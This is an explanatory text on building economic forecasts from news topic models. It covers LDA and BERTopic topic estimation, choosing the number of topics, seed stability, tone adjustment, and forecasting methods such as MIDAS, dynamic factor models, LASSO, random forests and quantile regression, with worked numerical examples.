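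Nobody knows the true number of topics in a real newspaper, so Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models*, tested the criteria on artificial text. They fitted LDA to economics journal articles, conference abstracts and German technology news. They then used LDA's generative process to produce 500 imitations of each collection, each with a known number of topics. The table shows the average number of topics each criterion selected.

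| Criterion | Journal articles (true number 38) | Abstracts (true number 12) | Technology news (true number 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC), which balances fit against complexity | 40.2 | 12.3 | 65.4 |
| Least similarity between topics | 53.4 | 9.4 | 63.5 |
| Highest coherence | 47.9 | 2.0 | 79.5 |
| OpTop, which measures fit to word frequencies | 55.8 | 31.7 | 88.0 |

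Coherence did worst on the abstracts, where it nearly always chose two topics. Both resembled true topics, but it missed the other ten. OpTop, which has no penalty for complexity, chose numbers of topics close to the largest that Bystrov and colleagues allowed, so it might have gone higher. The sBIC came closest to the true number on average for all three collections. It had two advantages that it may lack on a real archive. The artificial text follows LDA's assumptions exactly, and the team removed topics that were too similar to one another before generating it. They had also proposed using sBIC for LDA.

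*Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested coherence on artificial text. Choosing the number of topics by coherence gave the right number when every topic had its own vocabulary, but generally gave too few when topics shared words. A topic that merges two related themes can still have a sensible list of words, but the merger may make forecasts worse. For example, rising wages and rising unemployment both belong under "labour" but point in different directions for growth.

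In *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time varying news topics*, van Dijk and de Winter (2023) of the Dutch central bank found the usual tests for choosing the number of topics inconclusive on articles from the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. They chose a hierarchy of 4 broad topics, 16 narrower ones and 64 even narrower ones, partly because they could interpret the results. They also based the number four on the newspaper's editorial staff, who worked in four groups with themes that largely matched the topics.

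If forecasting is the only purpose, it makes sense to choose the number of topics, K, that forecasts best. Ferreira tried ten values between 5 and 50 and found that the best one depended on the target. One month ahead, it was 10 for inflation and 20 for the interest rate. Three months ahead, the best overall was 45, and most of those 45 topics had no theme that a person could name. Trying ten values and reporting the best score on the same test period overstates the gain, because the best score is partly luck. Ferreira reports all ten, so readers can see how much the results depend on K. Choosing a single K on earlier data and testing it on later data avoids this bias.

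### Documents, priors and vocabulary

The researcher must also decide what counts as a document. LDA learns from words that appear together in some documents but not in others. Nearly every FOMC statement mentions inflation, jobs and the interest rate, so whole statements provide little of this variation. Paragraphs usually cover one subject, and splitting the statements also raises the number of documents from 169 to 693. A newspaper article is generally short and focused enough to use whole.

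Priors matter more when documents are short. Steyvers and Griffiths recommend α = 50/K, which Ferreira adopted. The prior adds α imaginary words per topic, so this setting adds 50 to every document, whatever the number of topics K. Ferreira estimates the topics on paragraphs that average 43 words after cleaning, so the imaginary words outnumber the real ones. The whole statements he scores average 177 words, and there the prior supplies about a fifth of the total. It would count for more in the Fed's shorter statements of 2026. If cleaning leaves 75 of the 132 words in June's statement, the prior makes up 40% of the total and pulls every topic's share towards the average. A real change of emphasis between two meetings would then look smaller than it was.

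LDA software can change the priors without the researcher noticing. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) compared several LDA programs on the same collection, and MALLET tended to do best. MALLET adjusts its priors automatically during estimation, and researchers do not always document this, so two teams that both report "LDA with 80 topics" may have fitted rather different models.

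Preprocessing decides which words can form a topic. Van Dijk and de Winter began with 1,287,851 distinct words and kept 2,135, all nouns, reasoning that nouns best identify the subject of a sentence. Their vocabulary therefore excludes verbs such as "rose" and "fell", but they measure tone separately, from the original text. Standard software for reducing words to their stems worked badly in Dutch, so they did much of this by hand. Bybee and colleagues filtered less heavily and kept over eight times as many terms.

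A simple rule about which words to keep can remove important terms from the analysis. Foltas (2025), in *Quantifying Priorities in Business Cycle Reports*, estimated topics from 349 economic forecast reports by three German economic institutes and tested about 1,500 combinations of settings. It emerged only afterwards that the vocabulary had mistakenly excluded every term shorter than four letters, including acronyms such as "GDP" and "ECB". Foltas corrected the rule and fitted new models.

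### Does the same text give the same topics?

Gibbs sampling starts from a random assignment, so two researchers with the same text and settings can get different topics. Researchers usually make results reproducible by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the computer's "random" draws. This guarantees the same topics each time but does not show whether another seed would produce different ones.

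To see how much topics depend on the random seed, researchers refit the model with several seeds and compare the runs. Topic numbers are arbitrary, so topic 7 in one run may be topic 31 in the next. Researchers therefore usually pair the most similar topics and measure how much their top words overlap. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about education, used five additional seeds and found an average overlap score of about 0.34, which means roughly five words in common between two lists of ten. Overall measures of quality barely changed between runs, but individual topics did, and the paper cautions that its labels describe the topics from one seed.

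Of the topic counts that *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) tested, the seed made the most difference with 5 and the least with 200. A model with very few topics has to combine unrelated themes, and there are many ways to do that. Foltas found that the random start affected the results more than small changes to the priors did, so fitting several models near the best settings was more productive than refining the settings further.

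Agreement between runs does not show that the topics are right. Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 artificial collections of 1,000 documents from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics, presumably because all 50 used the same documents and so made similar mistakes. The exception was text in which no two topics shared a word, where LDA recovered each topic's top words very well but estimated the probabilities across the full vocabulary less accurately. Topics in financial news do share words, since "rate", "growth" and "market" appear in almost every subject.

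None of these experiments used a financial archive. A collection of several hundred thousand full-length articles probably gives steadier topics than one of short online posts. Bybee and colleagues say that their models with close to 180 topics all look very similar, which is encouraging, but their published topics come from a single run. A forecaster can check most directly whether the instability matters by fitting the model with, say, twenty seeds and forecasting with each. A gain over the benchmark that appears with only three of them is probably due to chance. If the gain appears with most of them, averaging the twenty forecasts makes better use of the runs than picking one, and does not require matching topics between runs.

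Van Dijk and de Winter also needed stable topics, because they refit their model every month on the latest fifteen years of news. They start each fit from the previous month's word counts instead of a random assignment, so a word moves to another topic only if the new text strongly supports the move. From one month to the next, each topic's word probabilities had a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. This method keeps a time series consistent, but a poor first fit would carry over into later fits.

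### Models that change one of LDA's assumptions

LDA treats the topics in a document as nearly independent, although an article on inflation is more likely than most to discuss interest rates. The correlated topic model estimates these correlations, which should help most with short texts, where a few words on one topic can inform the estimate of another.

LDA also keeps each topic's word probabilities fixed for the whole period, which causes trouble over several decades. German forecasters moved from "gross national product" to "gross domestic product", and because the two terms seldom appear often in the same report, LDA separates them. In long samples, Foltas explains, a report's topic shares then depend mostly on its publication date. A dynamic topic model divides the text into periods and lets each topic's word probabilities drift from one to the next. Hansson (2021), in *Evolution of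 topics in central bank speech communication*, fitted one to 7,379 speeches from nine central banks, with new word probabilities for each year from 1997 to 2020. Researchers can then check whether a topic on, say, bank supervision is still about the same subject twenty years later. The size of the yearly drift is a fixed setting in the software Hansson used, so the data do not determine how fast topics can change.

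Because 349 reports are too few for most dynamic models, Foltas handled changing language by counting how often two words appear near each other, instead of counting words by document. "Gross national product" and "gross domestic product" appear near the same words, so the method puts them in the same topic.

A structural topic model lets topic shares depend on facts about the document, such as its author or date. For the Beige Book, these could include the Federal Reserve district, since oil matters more in Dallas than in Boston. Forecasters need to choose these facts carefully, because if they include whether the economy was in recession, the topic shares will already reflect part of the outcome being forecast. Ferreira points out that the simple Gibbs sampler does not work for dynamic or structural models, which makes them harder to estimate.

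BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst introduced in 2022, groups documents by meaning rather than starting from word counts. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) describes its four steps. First, a pretrained language model turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A second program compresses the list to a few numbers, and a third groups documents that lie close together. Finally, a formula picks out words that are common in each group and rare elsewhere. BERTopic can group "The company will cut 500 jobs" with "500 layoffs at the firm" even though they share almost no words.

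For forecasting, the main difference from LDA is that BERTopic normally assigns each document to one topic. An article about layoffs at a bank goes to labour or to banking, whereas LDA would divide it between them. A topic's share of the news is then the proportion of articles assigned to it. This suits short newswire items better than long Fed minutes, though the researcher can first split the minutes into sentences or paragraphs. The researcher must also choose an embedding model and, in a historical test, consider when it was trained, since it may have been trained on text published after the forecast date.

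BERTopic usually groups short texts more consistently across runs than LDA does. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) ran three methods three times each, with 50 topics, on 12,747 online posts about the QAnon conspiracy movement. It measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two runs group the documents identically and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. BERTopic scored 0.87, a method based on a large language model 0.53, and LDA 0.14. The index puts LDA at a disadvantage because it requires a single topic for each post. A post that is 51% one topic and 49% another can switch groups after a tiny change in its shares, though that change would hardly affect a monthly average of the shares.

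BERTopic's score also varies. *TriTopic* (2026) reports only about 0.72 for standard methods of this kind, though it does so to make the case for a new method. On the QAnon posts, all three methods had negative coherence, meaning the top words of a typical topic appeared together less often than expected by chance. BERTopic scored highest, at −0.03.

Large language models can label topics or estimate them. Labeling is easier. The model receives a topic's top words, and perhaps a few typical articles, and suggests a name. LDA still estimates the topics, so the time series don't change. In the more ambitious approach, the model proposes the topics and assigns documents to them. A corpus of 22.5 million newswire articles is too large for a single prompt, so the model must process it in batches and then merge the overlapping lists of topics.

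The evidence on this approach is limited and already dated. The QAnon comparison used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, whose topics had by far the lowest diversity (0.09, against 0.70 for BERTopic) because they repeated many of the same words. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which LDA's topics were more coherent but the scores of language models were more stable. In the same work, more detailed instructions brought a model's interpretation of topics closer to that of human readers. Current models are much stronger, and testing one on financial news could well give different results.

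### Where topics go wrong

A model with too few topics combines distinct subjects. When Bybee and colleagues fitted only 50 topics to *The Wall Street Journal*, one of them combined "flight attendant" and "load factor" with "unsecured creditor" and "bankruptcy court". This accurately reflected the news, because several American airlines had gone bankrupt during those years. But a rise in this topic could mean either airline news, such as people flying less after a terrorist attack, or a wave of company failures. With 180 topics, airlines and bankruptcy had separate topics.

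A model with too many topics produces near-duplicates. Foltas's final model had 100 topics, of which seven concerned the labour market, including two on unemployment that differed mainly in how the institutes wrote about it. Each of these two captured only part of the discussion, so a rise in one could reflect just a change in wording. Foltas sorted 38 of the topics into eight subjects by hand and added up the shares within each subject, leaving out the rest because they were too vague, too specialised or not about economics. Bybee and colleagues used an algorithm to group their 180 topics into 23 broader themes by the similarity of their words. Shares can be added because the model assigns each occurrence of a word to only one topic.

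A topic can also capture a single event. Van Dijk and de Winter found this with more than 64 topics, and Bybee and colleagues found it with 250. Suppose one topic consists of the names and details of a bank that failed in autumn 2008. It fills part of the newspaper for two quarters and is close to zero in all others. Its weight in a forecasting equation therefore depends on those two quarters alone, which were among the worst on record. The topic fits the past well but may not respond at all when another bank fails, because that bank will have a different name. Plotting each topic's series over time reveals most of these cases.

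Some topics reflect habits of language. In the *Journal*, one topic contains the vocabulary of printed corrections and another contains the vocabulary of news conferences, and both rise steadily over the years. Bybee and colleagues keep them because they absorb words that would otherwise add noise to the economic topics. In a forecasting equation, however, their growth can mislead in the same way as the growing press coverage of the Beige Book.

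Labels cause a different kind of error, because they depend on the rule for choosing the words the labeller reads. Ranking by probability alone fills the lists with words like "price" and "company". Bybee and colleagues divide each probability by the word's overall frequency, which brings up terms like "iron ore". Van Dijk and de Winter give 40% of the weight to probability and 60% to how much more common the word is in the topic than elsewhere. One team might therefore label a topic "mining" and another label it "commodity prices", even if their estimates are identical.

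A wrong label does not change a forecast, because only the topic shares enter the equation, but it can make the explanation of the forecast wrong. If a model lowers its growth forecast because of a topic wrongly called "credit conditions", a policymaker may respond to a credit problem that does not exist. It is safer to name a topic after reading the twenty or so articles in which it has its largest share, chosen from several years, since a label that fits the articles from 2008 may not fit those from 1995.

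## Turning topics into predictors and fitting the forecasting model

A fitted topic model gives every article a share for each topic, but a forecasting equation takes one number per topic per month or quarter. Researchers average the shares within each period, sometimes adjust for tone, and put the series on a common scale. They then need an equation that can handle 80 or more of these series, even when the target has only 40 or 50 quarters of history.

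### From articles to a monthly series

Suppose that a newspaper prints only three articles in a month. (This month and the other worked examples in this section are invented.)

| Article | Words | Recession share | Tone | Share × tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 50% | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| B | 300 | 10% | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| C | 500 | 20% | −0.1 | −0.02 |

The simple mean of the three recession shares is 26.7%. Weighting each article by its length gives (200 × 50% + 300 × 10% + 500 × 20%) / 1,000 = 23%. The weighted figure is lower because the article with the highest recession share is also the shortest.

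Researchers use both kinds of average. Adämmer, Prüser and Schüssler (2023), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Tail Risk in Real Time*, took the simple mean of each month's articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, joined each day's articles into one document and calculated its topic shares, so long articles count for more than short ones. The daily averages that Ellingsen and colleagues use give a thin holiday edition the same weight as a thick regular edition. If articles A and B appeared on Monday and C on Tuesday, averaging by day would give 25%, the mean of 30% and 20%.

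Weighting by length suits an archive that mixes headlines with long features, because a twenty-word headline gives a topic model very little evidence and its estimated topic shares are mostly noise. If a newspaper's articles are of similar length, the simple mean works well. Using the same average throughout the sample matters more than which one is used, since switching between them partway through would make the recession share jump from 23% to 26.7% with no change in the news.

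*Dagens Næringsliv* does not appear on Sundays, so Thorsrud fills in Sunday's value by linear interpolation between Saturday's and Monday's. This does no harm when the target is quarterly GDP, but anyone who publishes a daily index has to wait for Monday's paper to calculate Sunday's figure. Adämmer and colleagues also tried adding separate averages for the last week of each month, since the latest news might matter most, but found no benefit.

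### Adjusting for tone

A topic share doesn't show whether the news is good or bad. The housing topic's share rises in both booms and crashes, so a fixed weight on it will be wrong in one of them. Larsen and Thorsrud deal with this by letting the weights drift over time. The alternative is to measure the tone of the text and multiply it by the topic share.

Adämmer and colleagues do this article by article, using a dictionary that gives each word a score between −1 and 1:

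tone of article = sum of its word scores / number of scored words

tone-adjusted topic = average over the month's articles of (topic share × tone)

In the table, the products are −0.30, +0.02 and −0.02, and their average is −0.10. Averaging the shares (26.7%) and the tones (−0.17) before multiplying would give only −0.04, because the result would no longer reflect that the gloomiest article was the one about recession. In the real data, their tone-adjusted housing topic turned from positive to negative as the collapse of the US housing market became apparent.

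For each topic and day, Ellingsen and colleagues measured the tone of only the article most about the topic, then multiplied the topic's share for that day by that tone. If the three articles had appeared on the same day, the recession topic would take its tone from article A, giving −0.6 × 26.7% = −0.16. This method needs little computation, but one unusual article can determine the sign for a whole day.

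The word list matters too. Ellingsen and colleagues used a psychological dictionary that, as Adämmer and colleagues point out, was not designed for economics. Ordinary word lists tend to treat "liability" as bad news, although in company accounts it is just an entry on the balance sheet. For the Dutch press, *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time-varying layered news topics* (van Dijk and de Winter, 2024) uses a translated financial word list with added Dutch terms, for a total of 1,672 words and phrases.

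Van Dijk and de Winter also divided the sum of the scores by the number of words in the article, whereas Adämmer and colleagues divided by the number of scored words. Take a 500-word article with ten scored words, each scored −1. Dividing by the scored words gives a tone of −1, as if the whole article were negative, while dividing by all the words gives −0.02, which reflects how much of the text is neutral. Van Dijk and de Winter found that the variants gave comparable results and kept the one that best fitted annual GDP growth. That choice involved a little hindsight, because nobody in 2003 could have compared the formulas on data up to 2020.

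Because an article's topic shares add up to one, its tone-adjusted shares add up to its tone. Van Dijk and de Winter use this to divide the newspaper's overall tone among its topics. At the start of the 2008 crisis only the financial-markets part fell, and the other three broad topics followed much later, whereas in 2020 all four fell together. Since the overall tone is the sum of these parts, it adds no information to a regression that already includes every tone-adjusted topic, and a forecaster should leave it out.

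Tone adjustment works less well when an article covers two subjects in different tones. A report that is half about layoffs and half about record share prices may have an overall tone near zero, which makes both of its tone-adjusted topics close to zero. Scoring each sentence or paragraph separately would help, but it would mean estimating topics from very short texts. The evidence on whether tone improves forecasts is mixed, so keeping the plain shares as well is sensible. Adämmer and colleagues use both, for a total of 160 text predictors from 80 topics.

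### Trends, scales and the topic to leave out

Some topics, like the news-conference vocabulary in *The Wall Street Journal*, drift for reasons unrelated to the economy. Suppose that topic rises steadily from 1% to 3% of the newspaper over twenty years. Its latest value is then about 1.7 standard deviations above its twenty-year average. With a weight of −0.4 per standard deviation, the drift alone lowers the growth forecast by 0.7 percentage points.

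Subtracting a straight-line trend removes a drift like this. Taking differences, meaning the change from one month to the next, also removes it but discards more information. A topic that stays at a crisis level for a year has differences of zero for most of that year. Differencing also amplifies noise. If each month's value were independent of the last, the differences would have twice the variance of the values. Ellingsen and colleagues found that topic series are much less persistent than economic indicators, so this added noise is a real problem for topics. Van Dijk and de Winter difference nearly all their economic indicators but keep the topics in levels.

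Topics also have more extreme values than economic statistics. Van Dijk and de Winter cap extreme monthly movements in their data at three times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) beyond the nearer quartile. Applied to a topic with quartiles of 1% and 2%, this rule would set the cap at 5%, so a month at 9% would count as 5%. The cap limits the effect of errors in the archive, but it also weakens the signal in the few months when the news is most unusual.

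The last transformation is to standardise, which means subtracting the series' average and dividing by its standard deviation:

z = (share − average share) / standard deviation

If the recession share has averaged 14% with a standard deviation of 6 points, a share of 23% this month gives z = (23 − 14) / 6 = 1.5. Standardising lets a forecaster compare the weights of large and small topics. Several of the methods below also need it, because otherwise the topics with the largest swings would dominate.

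An ordinary regression has to leave out one topic because the topic shares add up to one. Suppose the only topics are recession, markets and politics. If we raise all three weights by 1 and lower the constant by 1, every forecast stays the same, so we cannot tell from the data which set of weights is right. Dropping politics solves this, and the recession weight then measures the effect of moving space from politics to recession. Standardising the topics does not help, because any two of them still determine the third. Random forests, principal components and methods that penalise large weights can use all the topics.

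### One target, with topics added

The simplest forecasting equation is the ARX model, an autoregression with outside inputs. With one lag of the target and one standardised topic, it might be

y(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.3·y(t) − 0.4·z(t)

where y is GDP growth in percent. If growth is now 2% and the recession topic is at z = 1.5, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5%. If the topic were at its average, z would be 0 and the forecast 1.1%. The heavy recession coverage therefore costs 0.6 points of predicted growth.

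Most applications include more past values of the target. Adämmer and colleagues use twelve monthly lags. Ellingsen and colleagues leave the lags out to get a clean comparison between news and economic statistics, although including them tended to improve accuracy. Lags are normally worth including when the only goal is the best forecast.

In the version that Larsen and Thorsrud use, a threshold sets the drifting weight to zero whenever it becomes too small:

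weight used at time t = c(t) if |c(t)| is at least d, and 0 otherwise

If the threshold d is 0.1, a topic whose weight moves from −0.4 to −0.05 drops out of the equation, and it can return if the relationship strengthens. This flexibility also makes it easier to fit noise, which may be why the topic "Literature" appeared useful for predicting Norwegian investment.

An ARX model suits a forecaster with one target and a few topics chosen in advance for a good reason. Its forecasts are also easy to check by hand.

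### Several targets at once

A central bank usually wants forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates that are consistent with one another. A vector autoregression with outside inputs (VARX) has one equation for each target, and every target's past appears in every equation:

growth(t+1) = a₁ + b₁₁·growth(t) + b₁₂·rate(t) + c₁·z(t) + error

rate(t+1) = a₂ + b₂₁·growth(t) + b₂₂·rate(t) + c₂·z(t) + error

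Here a topic can affect the interest rate directly through c₂ and, a quarter later, through growth. If recession news lowers growth by 0.6 points and b₂₁ is 0.2, the rate forecast for the following quarter falls by a further 0.12 points.

The model has no equation for the topics z. It leaves out the economy's feedback on the news to keep the number of coefficients down. A full VAR with three targets, 80 topics and one lag has 83 equations with 84 coefficients each, or 6,972 in all. The VARX has only three equations and 252 coefficients, because it drops the 80 equations that forecast the topics.

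The simplification makes it harder to forecast beyond the first period. With the ARX equation above, growth next quarter is 0.5%, but the forecast for the quarter after that depends on next quarter's recession topic, which the model does not predict. If the topic stays at 1.5, the second forecast is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.05%. If the topic returns to average, it is 0.65%. A return to average is usually the better guess because topics are not very persistent. Ellingsen and colleagues avoid having to predict the topic by using a direct equation for each horizon, but this loses the consistency that made the VARX attractive.

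Larsen and Thorsrud combine the topics with the best predictive scores into a single weighted news index, which they put in a VAR with the economic variables. This keeps the feedback between the index and those variables, which they needed to trace the effects of news through the economy. Ferreira uses a VAR with topics from FOMC statements to forecast.

### Monthly topics and quarterly GDP

GDP is quarterly, while topics are monthly or daily. Averaging each topic over the quarter solves the mismatch but loses the order of events. A standardised recession topic averages 1 whether it goes 0, 1, 2 or 2, 1, 0 over the three months, although conditions are getting worse in the first case and better in the second.

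Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) keeps the months apart. In the unrestricted version that Ellingsen and colleagues use, each month has its own weight:

y(t+h) = a + β₀·x(latest month) + β₁·x(one month earlier) + β₂·x(two months earlier) + … + error

With β₀ = −0.3, β₁ = −0.1 and β₂ = 0, the worsening quarter lowers the forecast by 0.7 points and the improving one by 0.1. Forecasters can estimate each weight separately when a quarter has three monthly values. Daily values would require about 90 weights, which is too many to estimate separately, so forecasters make the weights follow a smooth curve with two or three parameters.

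A forecast made before the quarter ends lacks data for some months. At the end of January, the news for February and March doesn't exist yet, and the economic statistics for January may not be published for another month or more. Forecasters call this the ragged edge, because each series stops at a different date. Ellingsen and colleagues fill each gap with the average of that series up to then. For a standardised topic the average is zero, so this method assumes that the news will be normal for the rest of the quarter.

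This is simple but can waste information. In the example above, a quarter's first month gets zero weight because the later months are normally more informative. If January's recession topic is at 2 and the forecaster fills February and March with zeros, January's bad news has no effect on the forecast. Estimating a separate equation for forecasts made at the end of a quarter's first month avoids this, because its weight on January reflects what January's news implies when it is the latest available.

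The problem is smaller for monthly targets, because the forecaster can date every predictor by when it became available. To estimate December's value at the end of that month, Adämmer and colleagues use December's news and financial prices alongside November's economic statistics, so they have no missing values to fill in.

### Topics as readings of a hidden factor

A dynamic factor model starts from the idea that a few unobserved forces move most economic series. The topics go into the model alongside industrial production, share prices and the rest, as noisy measurements of those forces. Van Dijk and de Winter use 58 monthly indicators and 64 tone-adjusted topics. With a single factor f and one lag, their model for month m is

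x(i,m) = λ(i)·f(m) + noise(i,m), for each series i

f(m) = A·f(m−1) + shock(m)

y(m) = β·f(m) + error(m)

The first line links each series to the factor through its own loading, λ(i). The second describes how the factor changes over time, and the third links it to y(m), GDP growth over the three months ending in month m. Nobody observes y(m) directly, but its average over the quarter's three months must equal the published quarterly figure. If the three values are 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8%, quarterly growth is 0.5%.

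Van Dijk and de Winter first extract the factors from the part of the data with no gaps, then estimate the model's equations, and finally run the Kalman filter, which updates the estimate of the factor each time a new observation arrives. Suppose that before any January data arrive, the factor has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. The recession topic, which has a loading of −1 and a noise variance of 3, then has an observed value of 2, against a forecast of 0. The filter multiplies this difference by −1 / (1 + 3) = −0.25, so the estimate of the factor moves to −0.5 and its variance falls to 0.75. Weeks later, an indicator with a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1 has an observed value of −1, against a forecast of −0.5. The weight on this difference is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.43, and the estimate falls to about −0.71.

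This handles the ragged edge without a special rule. When a series has not been published yet, the model skips the update and uses its own prediction instead. The example also shows why news should matter most early in the quarter. The topic is the noisier of the two measurements, and it moves the estimate more only because it arrives first and differs more from its expected value.

Thorsrud applies the idea to daily data, combining daily topics and quarterly GDP in one model with loadings that change over time. The model produces a daily index of the Norwegian business cycle, and changes in the index can be split into contributions from each topic. Retriever builds its published index on the same framework.

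In a factor model, the topics are no longer exogenous in the sense used so far. The model forecasts the factor and, through the loadings, the topics too, although no one needs the topic forecasts. The number of coefficients stays manageable because the topics influence one another only through the factor.

The method suits nowcasting with many series that have different release dates. It is less suitable when the useful topics don't move with the other series, because a topic almost unrelated to them gets a small loading, however well it predicts GDP. The factors also depend on the mix of series. Van Dijk and de Winter's data include 18 financial indicators and 16 topics about financial markets, so financial conditions probably have a large influence on their factors before GDP enters the calculation. Their model also assumes that the noise in each series is independent of the noise in the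 others, which cannot be quite true of topics, since more space for one leaves less for the rest.

### Eighty topics and forty-four quarters

Ellingsen and colleagues allow six monthly lags for each of their 80 topics, which makes 480 weights. Their first estimation period, from 1985 to 1995, has at most 44 quarters. Ordinary regression cannot determine a unique set of weights from so few observations, so they fitted the MIDAS equation by three methods that limit its flexibility.

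The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) chooses the weights c that minimise

average squared error + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … )

where λ sets the size of the penalty. For standardised predictors that are unrelated to one another, this moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 0.2, a weight of −0.4 becomes −0.3 and a weight of 0.05 disappears. Ellingsen and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, the same rotating test that Bybee and colleagues used to check their number of topics, but with five parts instead of ten.

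The LASSO is a good choice when only a few topics matter and a forecaster wants to know which. When two topics are close substitutes, such as the two unemployment topics in Foltas's reports, it tends to keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily, and the choice can change with the next quarter's data. When Ellingsen and colleagues combined news and economic indicators to forecast consumption, the LASSO selected only about 5% of the news predictors on average. The selected predictors rarely stayed in the model for long, perhaps because a news topic tends to spike around particular events.

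Principal component analysis, by contrast, uses every topic. It replaces the 80 series with a few weighted averages that capture as much of their joint movement as possible. Ellingsen and colleagues use three, which did better in their tests than a number chosen by a statistical criterion. Six lags of three components leave 18 weights to estimate, down from 480. The method suits topics that carry overlapping information. But the components are computed without reference to the target, so the strongest one could reflect a change in the newspaper's layout that has nothing to do with growth.

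Random forests do not assume that effects are proportional. A regression tree splits past quarters into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recession topic was above 3% and, if so, whether the credit topic was above 2%. The forecast is the average growth in the group that the present quarter falls into. At each step the algorithm tries the possible predictors and cut-off points and keeps the split that reduces squared error most. One tree fits the past too closely, so Ellingsen and colleagues average the forecasts of 500 trees, each fitted to a random resample of the quarters with a random third of the predictors.

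A forest can represent an effect that appears only above some level of coverage, or only when two topics rise together. Ellingsen and colleagues found it the best method for news in most of their comparisons. However, its forecasts are averages of past outcomes, so they cannot fall outside the range of the outcomes used to fit it. The largest quarterly drop in Dutch GDP between 2003 and 2019 was 3.7%, in early 2009. A forest fitted to those years could not have forecast the 8.9% drop in 2020, regardless of the news coverage.

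Bayesian shrinkage pulls weights towards zero by treating large ones as unlikely from the start. If the ordinary estimate of a weight is −0.4 with a variance of 0.04, and the prior expectation is zero with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is −0.4 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = −0.08. A looser prior with a variance of 0.16 gives −0.32. Priors differ mainly in whether every weight gets the same treatment. Adämmer and colleagues compare three:

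- Ridge uses the same prior variance for all predictors, so all of them shrink together and none disappears. It suits a problem in which many topics each help a little.
- The horseshoe gives each predictor its own variance, drawn from a distribution with a peak at zero and long tails. Small weights shrink almost to nothing and large ones hardly change, which suits a problem with a few strong predictors.
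- The Bayesian LASSO also has a separate variance for each predictor, but pulls the large weights in more than the horseshoe does.

Ridge did best for extreme outcomes, which Adämmer and colleagues take as a sign that many weak predictors matter. This is compatible with the LASSO discarding 95% of the news predictors, because when many topics carry similar information, the LASSO can drop most of them without much loss. Its selection therefore doesn't show that the discarded topics are irrelevant, and anyone who reads the selected topics as "the" drivers of growth is likely to be misled.

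Gaussian process regression, which Adämmer and colleagues also use, compares the present month's predictors with those of every earlier month and bases its forecast mostly on what happened in the similar months, instead of using a list of weights. In its simplest setting, two months whose predictors are a distance d apart have a similarity of e^(−d²/2), which is 0.78 for d = 0.7 and 0.02 for d = 2.8. Like a random forest, it can capture thresholds and combinations, but its forecasts change smoothly, while a tree's forecasts jump.

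A forecaster can average the forecasts from several methods instead of choosing one. Suppose a news-based forecast had errors of +1 and −1 in two past quarters, and a forecast from economic statistics had errors of −1 and −1. Each has a mean squared error of 1. Their average has errors of 0 and −1, for a mean squared error of 0.5, because the errors cancel in the first of the two quarters. Ellingsen and colleagues combine six forecasts, one from each of their three methods applied to each of the two datasets, and choose the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors so far. They require the weights to be positive and add up to one, so the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest of the six.

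The weights must be estimated from past forecasts. Ellingsen and colleagues needed 24 quarters of these before they could start, and the weights were volatile at first. Equal weights need no history and often do about as well, so they are safer when the record is short. Combining forecasts also allows each dataset to be modeled with the method that suits it, whereas putting news and statistics into one large equation requires the same method for both.

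Random forests and Gaussian processes don't give each topic a weight that researchers can read off, so they need another way to find out which topics drive a forecast. Ellingsen and colleagues randomly shuffle the values of one predictor and measure how much the forest's forecast errors grow. This understates the importance of closely related topics, because the forest can still use one when the other's values are shuffled. Adämmer and colleagues fit a LASSO regression to the forecasts themselves, which gives a simple linear summary of any model.

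### Forecasting the bad outcomes

Every method so far gives a central forecast. A finance ministry may care more about how bad next quarter could plausibly be, and for that it needs a quantile. The 10% quantile is the value that growth should fall below one time in ten. Quantile regression estimates a separate equation for each one, so a topic can have a different effect on bad outcomes than on typical ones. Next to the equation for the typical outcome, the one for the 10% quantile might be

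typical outcome: y(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.3·y(t) − 0.4·z(t)

10% quantile: y(t+1) = −1.0 + 0.3·y(t) − 0.9·z(t)

With growth at 2%, a rise in the recession topic from 0 to 1.5 lowers the typical forecast by 0.6 points, from 1.1% to 0.5%, and the 10% quantile by 1.35 points, from −0.4% to −1.75%. An ordinary regression would show only the drop in the typical forecast.

The estimates come from minimising the quantile score, which also serves to judge the forecasts afterwards. For a quantile τ with forecast Q and outcome y, the score is

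(y − Q) × (τ − 1) if y is at or below Q, and (y − Q) × τ if y is above it

A lower score is better. Suppose the 10% quantile forecast is −1%. If growth is 2%, the score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If growth is −3%, the score is −2 × −0.9 = 1.8. Each point below the forecast adds nine times as much to the score as each point above it, so minimizing the score pushes the estimate down to a level that outcomes fall below only about one time in ten.

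A random forest can produce quantiles with a small change. The ordinary version keeps only the average outcome of each group, while a quantile forest keeps all the outcomes and weights each by how often it falls in the same group as the present month. Suppose outcomes of −4% have a total weight of 5%, those of −1% have a weight of 10%, and all others are higher. The 10% quantile is then −1%, because the running total of the weights rises from 5% to 15% at that value. The quantiles are always in the right order because they all come from one distribution. Separately estimated quantile regressions can cross, so that the 10% quantile lies above the 25% quantile, and the forecaster then has to sort them.

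Sokol (2026) uses a Bayesian VAR and quantile regressions to forecast inflation, unemployment and Treasury yields from data on central bank communication.

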